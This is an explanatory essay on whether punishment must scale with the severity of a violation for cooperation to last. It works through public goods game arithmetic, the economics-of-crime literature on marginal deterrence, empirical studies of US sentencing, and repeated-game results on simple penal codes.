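# The "fit the crime" condition: when punishment must scale with the violation for cooperation to last

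## What the condition says and the arithmetic behind it

Groups often keep their members cooperating by punishing those who don't. The "fit the crime" condition holds that this works only if punishment increases with the severity of the violation, so that a member who takes a lot from the others suffers more than one who takes a little. The phrase has a history in the economics of law, where Andreoni (1991) argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* that fines should rise with the seriousness of the infraction. In 2016 three economists applied the condition to the evolution of cooperation. They described it as critical in evolutionary models of why people punish strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off, but reported that bystanders at two German railway stations did not punish worse violations more severely.

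The claim matters to anyone who writes a list of penalties, whether for unpaid taxes, overfishing or broken safety agreements between AI companies. Taken literally, it is false at least as arithmetic, though it sounds obvious. A single fixed fine can deter every violation, and a fine can rise with severity without deterring any.

Severity here means how far an act falls short of what the group expects. It is easily confused with repetition. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, defines a graduated sanction as one that grows with the number of a person's past defections. That formula counts every defection equally, whatever its size, so someone who took one fish too many on three occasions would face a heavier sanction than someone who emptied the lake once.

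### The public goods game

Much of the research on cooperation and punishment uses the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The multiplier is large enough that each contribution increases the group's total money, but small enough that the contributor ends up with less than if they had kept it.

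Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, as in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally so that each player receives 0.4. The contributor gives up 1 token and gets back 0.4, so withholding a token leaves that player with 0.6 more and the other three players with 0.4 less each, or 1.2 less in total.

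*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* gives the totals for the same game. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24, so the free-rider gains 12 and the others lose 8 each. The free-rider's gain is the same whatever the others do, since a token kept is always worth 0.6 more to its owner than a token contributed. Four players who care only about money will therefore keep everything and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32.

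Punishment can change that sum, and it comes in two forms. *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) distinguishes formal sanctions, where a group adopts a rule and a central body applies it, from informal ones, where members reduce each other's earnings at a cost to themselves. These are usually called institutional punishment and peer punishment. In both, the penalty schedule is the set of penalties that go with each size of violation. An institution writes its schedule down in advance, while the schedule among peers is the pattern in how they actually punish.

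### What a fine has to do

Suppose the norm is to contribute all 20 tokens, and an institution sees every contribution and fines anyone who falls short. A flat fine of 5 makes small shortfalls unprofitable, since withholding eight tokens gains only 4.8. But withholding nine gains 5.4, which is more than the fine, and withholding all 20 gains 12, which leaves a profit of 7. A player who cares only about money would keep all 20 tokens with or without the fine, so the fine collects some revenue but doesn't change what that player contributes.

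A flat fine of 13 deters every violation, because none gains more than 12. A fine of 0.65 for each token withheld also deters every violation, because withholding a token gains only 0.6. Someone who contributes nothing pays 13 under either schedule, but a player who withholds a single token pays 13 under the flat fine and 0.65 under the per-token fine.

Kamei and colleagues give the general rule. If a contributed token returns *m* to its contributor and each token kept is fined *s*, a selfish player does best by contributing everything when *s* > 1 − *m*. With *m* at 0.4, the fine must exceed 0.6 per token.

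Putterman, Tyran and Kamei, in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, tested a schedule of this type in a laboratory game with five players and a return of 0.3 per token. The players voted on a maximum fine *a*, for contributing nothing, and on a contribution level *b* at which the fine disappears. If they chose to penalise keeping money, a player was fined *a*/*b* for each token short of *b*. A player gains 0.7 by keeping a token, so the schedule deters only if *a*/*b* is above 0.7. A maximum fine of 13 with *b* at 20 is 0.65 per token, which is too low here, though it is enough in the four-player game. A maximum fine of 8 with *b* at 10 works because it is steeper, at 0.8 per token, but it only gets selfish players to contribute ten tokens.

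In the calculations so far, the institution detects every violation. If it detects only one in four, a fine of 13 costs the violator 3.25 on average, and free-riding is profitable again. Assuming players weigh a fine by its average cost, both schedules must be four times as large to restore deterrence, with a flat fine of 52 or a graded fine of 2.60 per token. In general, if a violation gains the violator *g* and is detected with probability *p*, the fine must be above *g*/*p*.

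The expected penalty, which is the fine times the chance of having to pay it, must therefore match the gain. The smallest expected penalty that makes a given violation unprofitable is its minimum deterrent penalty. This is 0.6 for withholding one token, 6 for ten, and 12 for all 20 (strictly, slightly more, since the violator breaks even at exactly these amounts).

The fine of 52 is also more than a lone free-rider can pay, since they finish the round with 44 tokens. If the institution can take at most 44, it has to catch more than about 27% of full free-riders (12 divided by 44) for any fine to deter them.

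The minimum penalty needed to deter a violation rises with the violator's gain. This central part of the fit-the-crime condition is correct, but the actual penalty doesn't have to rise, because a flat penalty set above the highest minimum also exceeds all the lower ones.

All of this assumes that players know the schedule and care only about money. Real players come close to this when fines are large. In Tyran and Feld's *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), fines too small to make free-riding unprofitable failed when the experimenters imposed them. They worked much better when the players had voted for them, because the vote led players to expect cooperation from each other. Severe fines deterred free-riding almost perfectly, according to an earlier version of the paper. Peer punishment also seems to need a minimum strength. In Nikiforakis and Normann's *A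 Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2005), cooperation declined when each punishment took too little of the punished player's income. The minimum deterrent penalty is probably a good guide to fines imposed from outside, but a rougher one for groups that choose their own.

### Three different claims

"Punishment must fit the crime" can mean three things. It can mean that the penalty for every violation must exceed the gain, or that penalties must rise with severity, which is what the words suggest. It can also mean that each further step of violation must add more to the penalty than to the gain, so that withholding a ninth token is a net loss even for someone who has already withheld eight. A schedule can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The table applies five schedules to the four-player game, with every violation detected.

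| Fine | Net gain from keeping 1 token | Net gain from keeping 10 | Net gain from keeping 20 | Every violation costs more than it gains | Penalty rises with severity | Each further token costs more than it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 5 | −4.40 | +1.00 | +7.00 | No | No | No |
| 0.25 per token | +0.35 | +3.50 | +7.00 | No | Yes | No |
| Flat, 13 | −12.40 | −7.00 | −1.00 | Yes | No | No |
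| 13, plus 0.10 per token | −12.50 | −8.00 | −3.00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.65 per token | −0.05 | −0.50 | −1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fine of 0.25 per token rises with severity, as the condition demands, but it deters no one. It leaves a full free-rider with the same profit of 7 as the flat fine of 5, and it makes small violations profitable too. The flat fine of 13 deters everyone, even though it is the same for every violation. Rising penalties are therefore neither sufficient for cooperation nor, in this simple setting, necessary. Selfish players respond to whether the fine for a violation exceeds what they would gain from it.

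The strictest of the three requirements is that keeping each further token must be a loss. In a game where larger violations gain more, any schedule that starts from zero and meets this requirement also meets the other two. The requirement matters when a player has already broken the rule, or will break it whatever the fine. Under the flat fine of 13, a player who has kept one token owes the whole penalty and can keep the other nineteen with no further fine, gaining 11.4. Under a fine of 0.65 per token, the same player still loses a little on each additional token. Economists who study criminal law call this incentive marginal deterrence.

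### Harm and gain

Friedman (1981), writing on the theory of optimal punishment, distinguishes between measuring how bad a violation is by the damage to the victim and measuring it by the benefit to the criminal. In the public goods game, both measures rank violations in the same order, because each withheld token gains its owner 0.6 and costs the others 1.2.

Small changes to the game can alter the free-rider's gain and the harm to others independently. If the group grows to ten players and the multiplier rises to 4, a contributed token still returns 0.4 to each player. The gain from withholding it is still 0.6, but the harm to the others is now 3.6. A full free-rider does 72 tokens' worth of damage, up from 24, and a fine of 13 deters that player just as well as before. In the original four-player game, if one player has an outside use for money that makes each token kept worth 1.5, the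 harm is unchanged. That player's gain rises to 1.1 per token, or 22 for the full 20, so the fine of 13 leaves a profit of 9.

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how much the violator would gain, because people deciding whether to commit a violation compare the penalty with that gain. Harm to others affects their decision only if they care about those others.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that penalties should be based on harm rather than gain because courts make measurement errors. In their example, someone skips a precaution that costs $1,000 and thereby causes $10,000 of harm. If the court measures correctly, a penalty equal to either amount will deter (at exactly $1,000 the person breaks even, and they assume that such a person abstains). But if the court estimates the $1,000 gain at $950, a penalty based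 on gain leaves a profit of $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A court that bases the penalty on harm can underestimate by much more and still deter, because the acts most worth preventing cause far more harm than they yield in gain.

They illustrate this with a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms vary independently between $1 and $100, under a rule that penalises only acts judged to do more harm than good. In one case, the court can misjudge the gain or the harm by up to $1 each, and people know in advance which way it will err. Social welfare (all gains minus all harms) then falls 32% below its best level with gain-based penalties and less than 1% with harm-based ones. If the court can misjudge harm by up to $25, the losses are 35% and 4%.

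Much of that gap comes from setting the gain-based penalty exactly equal to the estimated gain, with no margin. Adding a dollar to each penalty would remove most of the loss in their first case. But regulators often don't know how large a margin they need, and basing the penalty on harm provides one without an estimate of the gain. In the four-player game, a fine equal to the harm would be 1.2 per token, which is twice the minimum and deters as long as the institution catches more than half of all violations. Harm-based penalties fail to deter acts that benefit the violator more than they harm others. An economist may accept such acts, but a group that wants to forbid them has to consider the gain when setting the penalty.

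### Where a flat penalty is a poor choice

If a flat fine of 13 deters everyone, nobody ever pays it, and its harshness towards small violations costs nothing. The case for graded penalties has to come from things the example leaves out:

- Punishing is costly. Peers pay for punishment out of their own earnings, and taking 13 from someone over one missing token uses up far more than deterrence requires.
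- Mistakes occur. Players slip and observers misjudge them, so some penalties land on people who meant to comply. Grading need not be smooth even then: Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, shows that once false convictions count as a cost, the best penalty sometimes jumps as harm increases.
- Temptations differ. A fixed fine deters a person less the wealthier that person is, a point Dari-Mattiacci et al. (2025) make in their work on fines that vary with income. Anyone who will pay a flat fine regardless may as well commit the largest violation available.
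- Penalties are capped. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) takes a person's entire wealth as the upper limit of a fine, and the limits in actual laws may be much lower. When the cap lies below what the worst violation requires, no schedule will deter it, and what remains to decide is how to treat the lesser ones.
- Punishers need a motive. Kamei and colleagues point out that selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round of a game, which makes their threats in earlier rounds empty. People do punish, though, and Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that they punish free-riders more the further these fall below the group's standard. Whatever drives them to do it, the schedule that comes out is a graded one.

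## Penalties set by law

The idea that a state should scale its penalties to the crime is much older than the economics of crime. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that the obstacles to a crime should be stronger the more it harms the public and the stronger people's motives for committing it. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1780, argued that the more harm an offence does, the more punishment it is worth imposing to prevent it.

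Both men were also thinking of people who will commit a crime whatever the penalty. If more serious crimes carry heavier penalties, these people have a reason to stop at a lesser one. Thomas More had made this point in 1516, in a passage of *Utopia* that the economics website Freakonomics reprints. More warned that a state which punishes theft and murder alike encourages the thief to kill the person he robs, since he faces no greater penalty for the murder and a dead victim can't testify.

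### The case for maximal penalties

The economist Gary Becker (1968) asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Police and courts cost money, and at some point catching one more offender costs more than it is worth. Becker therefore looked for the mix of spending and punishment that minimizes society's total loss from crime.

His framework leads to very harsh penalties. In the token game, a fine of 52 with a one-in-four chance of detection deters exactly as well as a fine of 13 with certain detection. Inspectors are expensive and fines cost little to collect, so the authority saves money by cutting inspections and raising the fine. It can keep doing this until the fine equals everything the offender owns. If the authority can choose a separate rate of detection for each offence, the same argument applies to each, and illegal parking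 and fraud end up with the same ruinous fine. The expected penalty for illegal parking would still be lower, because the authority would put much less effort into detecting it.

The argument for raising fines while cutting inspections depends on everyone having about the same amount to lose. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* shows that when wealth differs, the best fine is generally less than the richest people's wealth and may be less than most people's. Once a fine exceeds what a poorer person owns, raising it further takes nothing more from them, while the matching cut in inspections makes them less likely to be fined.

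Becker avoided maximal penalties by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. A penalty can then be too high, because it may deter offences that benefit the offender more than they harm others. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, doubted that this explains much. He asked what evidence there is that society values the satisfaction an offender gets from murder or arson.

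### Stigler's reply

Stigler's own objection was that offenders choose how much to offend. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. If the state executes people for minor assault, it has no harsher penalty left to deter them from murder. The missing incentive to commit the lesser crime is called marginal deterrence, a term Stigler seems to have coined.

Stigler wanted the expected penalty to rise with the offender's gain, so that nobody profits by moving up to a larger offence. This corresponds to the strictest requirement in the token game, that the penalty for withholding each further token must exceed the gain from it. The fine doesn't have to account for the whole increase, because Stigler expected the state to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of being caught and therefore the expected penalty.

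Without that extra effort, a thief can face less risk of conviction from one large crime than from several small ones. A thief who runs a 10% risk of conviction each time has about a 65% chance of at least one conviction over ten thefts of $500. A single theft of $5,000 brings in the same money at a 10% risk. Stigler concluded that this alone gives criminals a strong incentive to attempt fewer, larger thefts. But valuable targets are usually harder to rob, since their owners pay for guards and safes. He thought this was why public penalties for theft do not rise in proportion to the sum stolen.

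### Players with different temptations

So far, every player in the token game gained 0.6 by withholding a token, and a flat fine of 13 deterred them all. The result changes when some players can gain more than others by withholding.

A heavily tempted player might gain 1.0 from each of the first ten tokens withheld and 0.6 from each of the rest, perhaps because the first ten would pay off an urgent debt. Under a flat fine of 13, the player withholds all 20 tokens, gaining 16 and keeping a profit of 3. Under a fine of 0.65 per token, the player withholds only ten, because each of the first ten brings a profit of 0.35 and each one after that loses 0.05.

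A mildly tempted player gains 0.8 from withholding each of the first ten tokens and 0.3 from each of the rest, or 11 in total. The flat fine of 13 deters this player completely. The fine of 0.65 per token leaves a profit of 0.15 on each of the first ten, so the player still withholds those.

Grading therefore limits large violations but can permit small ones. With one player of each type, the flat and graded fines lead to equal harm, because the players withhold 20 tokens in total under either fine and each withheld token costs the rest of the group 1.2. The graded fine leads to less harm than the flat one if heavily tempted players outnumber mildly tempted ones, and to more if they are outnumbered. If the violators' gains are subtracted from the harm, as Becker does, the net loss with one player of each type is 8 under the flat fine and 6 under the graded one.

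| Fine | Highest fine possible | Heavily tempted player withholds | Mildly tempted player withholds | Total harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 13 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.65 per token | 13 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 9.3 for up to 14 tokens, 13 for more | 13 | 14 | 0 | 16.8 |
| 1.05 per token | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-step fine does better than either of the simple schedules with the same maximum. It is just high enough to deter the mildly tempted player, who could gain at most 9.2 by withholding 14 tokens. It also leaves the heavily tempted player slightly better off withholding 14 than 20, with a profit of 3.1 instead of 3. But the institution has to know both players' temptations almost exactly to find these numbers, and a real authority rarely does.

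Without the limit of 13, the institution can deter both players with either a flat fine of 17 or a fine of 1.05 per token. The case for grading penalties to limit large violations is therefore strongest when the authority can't impose a penalty large enough to deter everyone.

### Why small offences may get less than they deserve

One reason it often doesn't work to raise the penalty and cut detection is that the same inspectors find offences of every size. A tax auditor who goes through a company's books may discover a missing receipt or a hidden bank account. If the tax office cuts audits and compensates with a huge fine for missing receipts, hidden accounts also become less likely to be found, and the office can't offset that if the penalty for them is already at its maximum. It does better to run as many audits as serious fraud requires, and moderate fines are then enough for small offences.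 If audits catch one offender in three, a fine of three times the harm makes the expected fine equal to the harm. An offence that does $100 of harm then carries a $300 fine, and fines rise with harm up to the most the offender can pay.

The second obstacle is Stigler's point that people choose between offences. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), Shavell found that penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm when people can choose than when each person has only one harmful act available. The steeper rise gives people who will offend anyway a reason to choose the less harmful act. This result assumes that the authority detects all the acts at the same rate. If the authority can set its detection effort separately for each act, the best penalties are equal again, as in the argument for maximal fines.

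When the penalty for the larger offence is already at its limit, lawmakers can make the schedule steeper only by lowering the penalty for the smaller one. Suppose a factory can discharge a little waste, which does $100 of harm, or a lot, which does $500. Inspectors catch one discharge in four and a factory can pay at most $1,200, so the expected fine for the large discharge can't exceed $300. An expected fine of $100 for the small discharge seems right, since that equals the harm.

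But consider a factory that would save $80 with the small discharge and $310 with the large one. After expected fines, it would lose $20 on the small discharge and make $10 on the large one, so it chooses the large one, and society loses a net $190. If the authority cuts the expected fine for the small discharge to $60, the factory makes $20 on it and switches, and the net loss to society falls to $20.

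The cut also leads a different factory to start polluting, one that would save $70 with the small discharge and has no use for the large one. This costs society a net $30. On these figures, the cut is still worthwhile if five such factories start polluting for every one that switches, but not if six do.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model people who choose among harmful acts ranging from trivial to severe. The authority monitors every act at the same rate but can prosecute and punish some acts more than others. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the authority should legalise some range of very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise more slowly or more quickly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution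 and punishment.

The token game shows one way that legalising small violations can help. Suppose the institution can fine a player at most 6.1. A flat fine of that size is almost useless, because both players still withhold all 20 tokens, doing 48 tokens' worth of harm. If the institution instead lets everyone keep ten tokens without a fine and charges the full 6.1 for keeping any more, both players stop at ten, since the second ten would gain even the heavily tempted player only 6. This halves the harm, because the whole penalty now deters players from going beyond the small violation to the large one.

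Mookherjee and Png's model also implies that an authority should lower penalties when catching offenders becomes more expensive, although one might expect it to raise them to make up for catching fewer. *Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) explains why, using three offences. When monitoring becomes more expensive, the authority does less of it and legalises the minor offence to save money. Less monitoring makes the serious offence more attractive to people who were committing the moderate one. The serious offence already carries the maximum penalty, so the authority can keep them from switching to it only by reducing the penalty for the moderate one.

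When all potential offenders are alike, however, the authority in the model should permit everything up to one chosen level and impose the maximum penalty on everything above it, as Crinò and colleagues explain. This flat penalty with a threshold fits the original token game, where all the players face the same temptation. In this theory, penalties are graded because people differ in ways the authority can't observe.

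Whether penalties should rise with harm depends on the details of the model. Thomas (2015) studied offenders who can spend time or effort avoiding a worse outcome, for example by checking that a house is empty before burgling it. The best fine for the basic offence is then below the maximum, even when that offence is severe, so that offenders still have a reason to take care. By contrast, Wilde, in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (1992), built a general model of penalties across different crimes and found only in special cases that more harmful acts must receive greater penalties.

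### When harsher penalties make conviction less likely

All these models assume that the authority can change the penalty without changing the chance of conviction. Andreoni dropped that assumption. He argued that when a court may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, a harsher penalty makes conviction less likely, because juries want to be more certain when a guilty verdict would do more harm to an innocent defendant. Setting the highest possible penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime.

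Suppose, in the token game, that a court convicts every free-rider when the fine is 13, 80% of them when it is 20 and only 25% when it is 44. The expected penalties are then 13, 16 and 11. A full free-rider gains 12, so only the largest fine fails to deter one. Raising a fine increases the expected penalty only if the fine grows by a larger factor than the chance of conviction shrinks. Between 20 and 44, the fine grows by a factor of 2.2, but the chance of conviction shrinks by a factor of 3.2.

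Andreoni's argument for grading penalties doesn't rely on offenders choosing between crimes. A severe penalty probably makes juries most reluctant to convict when the offence is small, since they have little reason to risk ruining an innocent person over it. The argument needs someone with discretion over the verdict, so it is much weaker for automatic fines from speed cameras.

Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence directly, as Stigler pointed out, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending. If the institution mistakenly fines one compliant player in ten, a player who contributes everything can expect to lose 1.3 under the flat fine of 13. Free-riding then adds only 11.7 to the expected fine, less than the 12 the player gains from it, so the fine no longer deters. A higher fine would restore deterrence but would also take more from innocent players. In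 Rasmusen's model, a greater penalty also gives the court more reason to take care over each verdict, and the simple case for maximal fines leaves out the expense of that care.

### Do actual sentences follow the theory?

Crinò and colleagues tested Mookherjee and Png's model on American prison sentences. Their main sample is 8,071 prisoners from a 2004 national survey who committed their offences between 1953 and 2003. They ranked the offences on the 43 levels of the federal sentencing guidelines, which run from attempted trespassing to first-degree murder.

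Average sentences for offences at the top of the ranking were 30 times longer than for those at the bottom. The sample leaves out prisoners with life or death sentences, so the real increase in sentences is probably steeper. In a separate analysis of each of 40 states, sentences rose with the level of the offence in all but Utah and Massachusetts, for which the sample had only 42 and 56 prisoners. Among the states where sentences rose, the steepness varied greatly, and the slope in Oregon was 23 times the slope in Minnesota.

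Penalties that rise with the severity of the crime are weak evidence for the theory, because legislators who had never thought about deterrence would also punish murder more than trespassing. Crinò and colleagues acknowledge that retribution or religious law can produce the same pattern, so they tested predictions more specific to the model. One is that a higher maximum penalty should lengthen sentences for lesser crimes too, since it leaves more room to grade them. They used the death penalty as a sign of a high maximum and found that sentences for crimes at the same level were at least 19% longer in states that had it, a difference of about 2.4 years for the average prisoner.

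States that favour the death penalty may simply be harsher in general, so the researchers also compared each state with itself before and after it introduced or abolished the death penalty. The association became larger. Such changes were infrequent in most states, though, so this comparison depends on what happened around a few particular years, and a state might well bring back executions and lengthen sentences in response to the same rise in concern about crime.

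They measured the cost of detection by police wages. Where these wages were one standard deviation lower, sentences were about 8% longer, or roughly one extra year. Mookherjee and Png's model implies this direction, which is the opposite of what one would expect if states used long sentences to make up for expensive policing. But police wages mostly follow wages in general, which alone account for about three quarters of their variation. States with low police wages are largely states with low pay overall, and they may have longer sentences for reasons unrelated to detection. The association did remain after controlling for economic conditions and when comparing the same state over time.

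Both associations were stronger for more serious crimes. They were also stronger in states with greater income inequality, which the researchers took as a sign that people differ more in what they could gain from crime. Both disappeared at the lowest level of inequality in the data, in West Virginia in 2003. This fits the theory's claim that grading is a response to differences between people, although income inequality is a rough measure of those differences.

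These tests concern how states set sentences, not whether graded sentences lead offenders to commit lesser crimes. On the second question, Crinò and colleagues offer only suggestive figures. In the late 1990s, states with high crime rates punished serious crimes less, and minor crimes more, than other states did. A few years later the pattern had reversed, and crime in these states, especially violent crime, had fallen faster than elsewhere. But states selected for unusually high crime in one period tend to move closer to the average in the next, whatever they do, and crime was falling in both groups. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, the working-paper version of the study, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) also reported that crimes were less severe where sentences rose more steeply with the severity of the crime. Marginal deterrence would produce this pattern, but this is again a correlation,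 and a state with few serious crimes may find it easier to reserve long sentences for them.

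## Penalties the players must carry out themselves

Countries that sign a trade agreement and firms that secretly agree to keep prices high usually have no authority above them that can set a fine in advance and collect it, as a tax office can. They can punish a cheater only by changing their own behavior afterwards. The countries raise their tariffs again, the firms flood the market, and AI developers that had agreed to slow down could go back to racing. Game theorists study these situations as repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what the others did before.

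Suppose the four players in the token game play it indefinitely, with no institution to fine them. They agree to contribute all 20 tokens every round, and if anyone falls short, they all keep everything from then on. Each player earns 32 a round while the agreement lasts and 20 a round after it collapses. A player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains 12 once and loses 12 in every later round.

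Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.6, a token in the next round is worth 0.6 tokens now, and a token in the round after that is worth 0.36. Losing 12 tokens in every later round is the same as losing 12 × δ/(1 − δ) now, so keeping all 20 tokens isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.5. Keeping one token gains only 0.6, so the threat of collapse deters it even when δ is as low as 0.05.

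The collapse is a flat penalty, equally bad for everyone whether the cheater kept one token or 20, so it provides no marginal deterrence.

### Why one punishment can be enough

A threat works only if the others would carry it out. Game theorists look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan that no player would gain by abandoning alone, even after someone has broken the agreement. The threat of collapse meets this condition because a player whose partners keep everything does best to keep everything too. Harsher threats often require the punishers to hurt themselves, so the punishers also need a reason to carry them out.

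Earlier theorists made the punishment fit the crime for players who care about the distant future as much as the present, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The other players punish a cheater just long enough to wipe out the gain, so a larger gain brings a longer punishment. They also punish anyone who refuses to take part, for long enough to make refusing unprofitable, and so on. Each punishment may have to be harsher than the one it enforces. This becomes a problem when players discount the future, because there is then a limit to how much a future punishment can hurt.

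Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that players who discount the future don't need such a long list of punishments. Each player has a worst equilibrium, the credible plan that leaves that player with the least. The others can switch to it after a violation of any size by that player, so there is no need, in Abreu's words, to "make the punishment fit the crime." If the player also violates the terms of the punishment, the others restart it. Abreu called this a simple penal code. Four players need only five plans, one for cooperating and one for punishing each of them.

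To prove this, we can take any plan that keeps the players cooperating, however many different punishments it uses, and replace every punishment of a given player with that player's worst equilibrium. Every violation is then at least as unattractive as before, so the players still cooperate. The new punishments are credible because they are equilibria themselves. As with the flat fine of 13, their harshness harms no one while everyone complies.

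Abreu illustrated this with two firms that each choose low, medium or high output. Ray works through the example in his lecture notes, *Repeated Games* (2006). Each cell gives the profit of the firm choosing the row, followed by the other firm's profit.

| | Other firm: low | Other firm: medium | Other firm: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
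| High | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each, but either can earn 15 for one round by switching to medium output. Without an agreement, both would produce medium output and earn 7 each. The threat of producing medium output forever deters cheating if δ is at least 5/8.

A different threat works for slightly less patient firms, as long as δ is at least 3/5. Both firms produce high output for one round, losing 15 each, and then return to low output. A firm could avoid its loss by producing low output in that round, but the punishment would then restart. Abreu's earlier paper, *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), describes such punishments as a stick followed by a carrot.

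In the harshest punishment in the example, the cheater produces low output forever while the other firm produces high output, so the cheater earns 0 and the punisher earns 7. The punisher could earn 15 by switching to medium output, but would then be punished the same way. This works if δ is at least 8/15, or about 0.53. Harsher punishments let less patient firms cooperate, and the firms don't have to adjust any of them to what the cheater did.

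Abreu's argument holds even when players don't know exactly what they will face later. Carroll (2021) derived an optimal penal code for a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones when nobody knows which game comes next. But the argument requires that the response to a violation can wait until the next round. When everyone moves at the same time, nobody sees a violation until the round is over. The players then face the same future game whatever the violation was, so they can respond to every violation in the same way.

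### When someone can respond at once

In many real dealings, the parties move in turn. A firm enters a market and its rival decides whether to start a price war, or a buyer makes a low offer and the supplier decides whether to accept it. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2017) showed that simple penal codes can fail in such cases.

Their basic example, set out in the 2015 working paper of the same title, lasts two periods. In the first, an entrant either stays out of an incumbent's market (L) or enters it with product M or R. If the entrant chooses M, the incumbent sees this and either fights or gives way. The incumbent cannot fight product R. In the second period, both players choose A, B or C at the same time. They earn 6 each if both choose A, 4 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ.

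The following plan keeps the entrant out. Each pair of numbers gives the entrant's payoff and then the incumbent's.

| First period | First-period payoffs | Second period | Total payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0, 11 | Both choose A | 6, 17 |
| M, and the incumbent fights | 1, 5 | Both choose B | 5, 9 |
| M, and the incumbent gives way | 6, 6 | Both choose C | 8, 8 |
| R | 3, 3 | Both choose C | 5, 5 |

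If the incumbent gives way, the entrant gains 6 in the first period by choosing M. The worst second period in the plan, where both choose C, offsets only 4 of that gain. So the entrant stays out only if it expects a fight, which reduces its first-period payoff for choosing M to 1.

Fighting also lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1, from 6 to 5. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent will fight only if the second period makes up for that loss. But both players always earn the same in the second period, so anything that rewards the incumbent for fighting also rewards the entrant who broke the agreement. Choosing B after a fight gives the incumbent enough reason to fight, since it gets 9 from fighting and 8 from giving way, while still deterring the entrant, who gets 5 from M and 6 from staying out.

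The players can't use the same second period after R:

- If both choose B after R as well, the entrant earns 7 from R and no longer stays out.
- If both choose C after a fight as well as after R, the incumbent earns only 7 from fighting. It gives way instead, and the entrant earns 8 from M.
- If both choose A in the two cases, the entrant earns 7 from M and 9 from R.

M is the more tempting violation and carries the larger total penalty, although the second period is milder after M than after R. It is milder because the entrant has already lost 5 in the fight. The entrant loses another 2 when the players choose B instead of A, for a total of 7. After R, the whole penalty of 4 falls in the second period.

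The order of moves causes the problem. If the incumbent had to choose between fighting and giving way without seeing what the entrant did, C after every violation would work. The incumbent would lose nothing by planning to fight, because the entrant stays out and the fight never happens.

With these payoffs, the result also depends on the players choosing A, B or C without randomizing. If they could toss a coin in public to decide between B and C, each would get 3 on average. They could use the coin after either a fight or R, and nobody would gain by departing from the plan, though the incumbent would be indifferent between fighting and giving way.

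An earlier version of the paper, *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2004), uses payoffs that avoid this weakness. With those payoffs, the second period must be worth between 3 and 4 to each player after one violation and at most 2 after the other, so no single response to both violations works, even one that depends on a coin flip.

The 2004 version also includes a variant in which the incumbent can fight either violation, giving up 2 to fight one and 4 to fight the other. The incumbent will make the larger sacrifice only if the best possible second period follows, worth 5 to each player. After the smaller sacrifice, the second period must be worth between 3 and 4. The entrant stands to gain 5 from the violation that requires the larger sacrifice and 6 from the other. In this variant, the second period depends mainly on how much the incumbent gave up by fighting. A "fitting" punishment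 here is tailored to the violation, but it isn't always harsher for a worse one.

### Small and large betrayals in a partnership

Mailath and colleagues found a stranger pattern in a repeated investment game. In each round, a buyer and a supplier can each invest a fixed sum. If both do, the buyer offers the supplier a price for its part of the work. If the supplier accepts, the buyer pays the price and keeps the revenue. If the supplier refuses, both lose their investments. If the game were played only once, the buyer would offer next to nothing and the supplier would accept, since its money is already spent. Knowing this, the supplier wouldn't invest, which economists call the hold-up problem.

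Suppose each investment costs 10, the revenue is 30 and δ is 0.6. The formulas in the 2015 paper then give 15 as the highest price the partners can sustain, which leaves each a profit of 5 a round. Future profits are worth 7.5 to each partner today (5 × 0.6/0.4).

The supplier can threaten to stop investing after a low offer, which would cost the buyer 7.5. This deters the buyer from cutting the price by less than 7.5, but not from offering zero, which would save the buyer 15. The supplier must therefore refuse very low offers on the spot. Refusing means giving up the price on offer, so the supplier will do it only if the partnership then continues. Continuing is worth 7.5 to the supplier, so it will refuse any offer below 7.5 but none above.

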